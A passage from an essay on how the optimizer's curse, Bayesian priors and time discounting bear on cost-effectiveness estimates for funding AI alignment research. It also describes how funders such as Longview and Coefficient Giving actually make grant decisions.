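titotal was surprised to find no discussion of the curse in connection with the CCM. Rethink Priorities had in fact told readers, before releasing the CCM, to combine its results with a prior, though without discussing the effect of picking the highest one. A commenter on the forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* asked whether anybody used the CCM to decide what to fund, and considered its ranking close to random.

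### How wide should the prior be?

The calculation above used a prior with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how the result changes with a wider prior, for a project that looks 1,000 times better than typical and has the same error of 2.6.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Ratio between projects at the 95th and 5th percentiles | Projects at least 1,000 times better than typical | Adjusted advantage, median | Adjusted advantage, mean |
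|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 in 400 billion | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 720 | 1 in 3,600 | 13 | 46 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 1 in 94 | 52 | 360 |

The third column is the best argument against a narrow prior for research. A funder who uses a standard deviation of 1 assumes that practically no project is 1,000 times better than typical, which the Green Revolution alone makes hard to believe. In titotal's simulation, speculative projects do badly because their true effects vary no more than those of grounded ones. If their true effects varied four times as much, they would deserve the same weight as grounded ones, 0.8. The effects of research plausibly vary more than those of delivering a known treatment, since most research changes nothing and a little changes a great deal.

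But a wide prior can also make a project look worse. David Barry, a commenter on the GiveWell essay, started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed that only the best 5% of charities doing this work achieve it. If the cost of saving a life varies by a factor of ten across the middle 95% of charities, the typical one saves a life for $260. If it varies by a factor of 10,000, the typical one spends $4,500. When an estimate describes the best cases, as a research proposal often does, more variation makes the typical case worse by comparison.

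A funder with enough results could estimate the width instead of guessing it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the width from the options themselves, by comparing the variation in their results with the variation that error alone would produce. It works for beers and, to some extent, for health programmes. A funder of alignment research has guesses about basis points rather than results, and can't tell how much of the variation in those guesses is real.

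A prior with a standard deviation of 2 or 3 seems easier to defend than one of 1, but that is a judgement about research in general. With such a prior, the funder's advantage is somewhere between 46-fold and 360-fold on average, and it is reasonable to find that range too wide to act on. The adjustment gives a good reason to disbelieve the estimate of 1,000, but only a vague idea of what should replace it.

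### Less weight on distant benefits

A funder might also trust an estimate less the further ahead it reaches. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Bernard (2023) tried to measure how much less. He took eight randomised trials of aid programmes, such as cash grants and deworming, that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, he used a statistical method to predict the later results from the earlier ones, then compared the predictions with the actual results.

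The predictions got worse only slowly. In standardised units, the variance of the error grew by about 0.0009 a year, while the true effects had a variance of 0.054. Bernard put these figures into the weight formula, extended the trend, and found that an estimate should count for 10% of its face value after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years. Under other assumptions about how fast the error grows, the 10% point falls between 68 and 13,276 years. The measured growth was also too small to distinguish from zero.

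The effect on the CCM's results is smaller than you would expect from those figures. If the small alignment project's benefits are spread evenly over the model's thousand years, Bernard's preferred estimate leaves about 18% of them, which lowers the result from 1,718 DALYs averted per $1,000 to about 300. His harshest case leaves about 3%, or 60 DALYs. Even that is well above GiveWell's bar of 21, which the same discount would also lower. But the alignment project falls behind cage-free campaigns, whose benefits come within a few years.

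Bernard acknowledges that twenty years of data on cash grants provide little evidence about the next thousand years. He also assumed that the prior is equally wide at every time horizon. If the funder thinks the variation in projects' true effects grows over time as fast as the error in the estimate, the estimate loses no weight as the horizon lengthens.

Discounting the distant future doesn't resolve the main uncertainty about the theory programme, which is whether its chance of finding a solution is 0.1% or 0.01%. That depends on what a few researchers will do in the next few years, so a funder could weight the distant future perfectly and still misjudge the programme's cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten.

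### What funders do in practice

The clearest use of explicit models among funders of alignment research is in deciding how much money goes to AI safety as a whole. Rethink Priorities uses the CCF model to set the AI fund's share. Longview's staff then choose the individual grants, and the most detailed outside account of their process describes it as based on judgement.

That account is a few years old. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, reviewed Longview for Giving What We Can, which advises donors and had helped start the fund. He found that Longview had no clear metric for how much good a grant does and no fixed threshold for funding one. Its staff ranked the options informally and funded those at the top. They told him that maintaining a metric would take time away from finding and assessing grants, and that they made few enough grants to compare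 them directly. Townsend came to think that working without a metric might be the right decision. He was impressed by how carefully the staff considered expert opinion, possible harm and whether someone else would fund the work.

Other funders have used numbers more. The Long-Term Future Fund had a metric and a bar when Townsend wrote, but one fund manager guessed that managers made explicit rough calculations for only 5% to 20% of grants. Sempere says grant evaluators more often rely on expert intuition and an unstated bar.

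The largest funder's recent accounts are mostly about speed and staff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and now gives substantially more and decides faster. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for trainee grantmakers, describes the work as investigating grants, writing them up and helping to found new organisations. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff have shifted towards finding people to fill gaps that had attracted no good applications, which takes far more staff time per dollar. A model can help identify which gaps are important, but it is little help in choosing who should lead a new organisation.

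Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, wrote in a comment on *The best cause will disappoint you* that the optimizer's curse is "an issue for us" too. He gave it as one reason to favour worldview diversification, dividing the budget among several moral and empirical outlooks before looking for the best grants within each. This limits how much money is allocated because of one inflated estimate, but it doesn't reduce the curse's effect on the choice of grants within the AI budget, where the estimates are just as noisy.

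Another commenter recommended what Karnofsky calls cluster thinking. In this approach, a funder considers a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of any uncertain one, so that a shaky argument for a 100,000-fold advantage counts no more than a shaky argument for a tenfold one. The commenter pointed out that successful forecasters also combine several models. A reply noted that forecasters combine *predictions*. A funder who averages several models' predictions and then maximises expected value will still follow the most extreme model, so the funder has to limit each model's influence on the decision itself.

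Funders have checked very few of their estimates against results. Townsend found that forecasts were an optional part of Longview's process, and that Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant, so the checks probably leave out many of the grants that went badly. He checked one older grant himself using public information, and the grantee had done at least as well as Longview forecast. Those forecasts were about the grantee's own performance and did not cover how much risk its work removed.

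Rethink Priorities promises annual reports with benchmarks for success and failure and a public account of its mistakes. It plans to estimate the impact of its grants with its own models of cost per unit of impact. For AI safety, those estimates could be just the original guess multiplied by the amount spent. A useful check would have to compare forecasts with observable outcomes, such as whether a team proved the result it was aiming for or whether a developer adopted its method.

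Such forecasts could also help the funder decide whether to pay for the theory programme. Suppose the funder first pays $5 million for work towards an early milestone, and pays the other $45 million only if the team reaches it. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that the team has a 90% chance of reaching the milestone if the programme would eventually succeed, and a 10% chance if it would fail. The funder then spends about $9.5 million on average and keeps 90% of the expected benefit. The price per basis point falls from $100 million to about $21 million if the chance of a solution is 0.1%, and from $1 billion to about $211 million if it is 0.01%.

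The funder still doesn't know which chance is right, but gets almost five times as much for the money either way. The gain depends on finding a milestone that doomed programmes usually fail to reach, and such a milestone may be hard to find in theoretical work. If half of the doomed programmes reached it, the price at a 0.1% chance would fall only to about $61 million.
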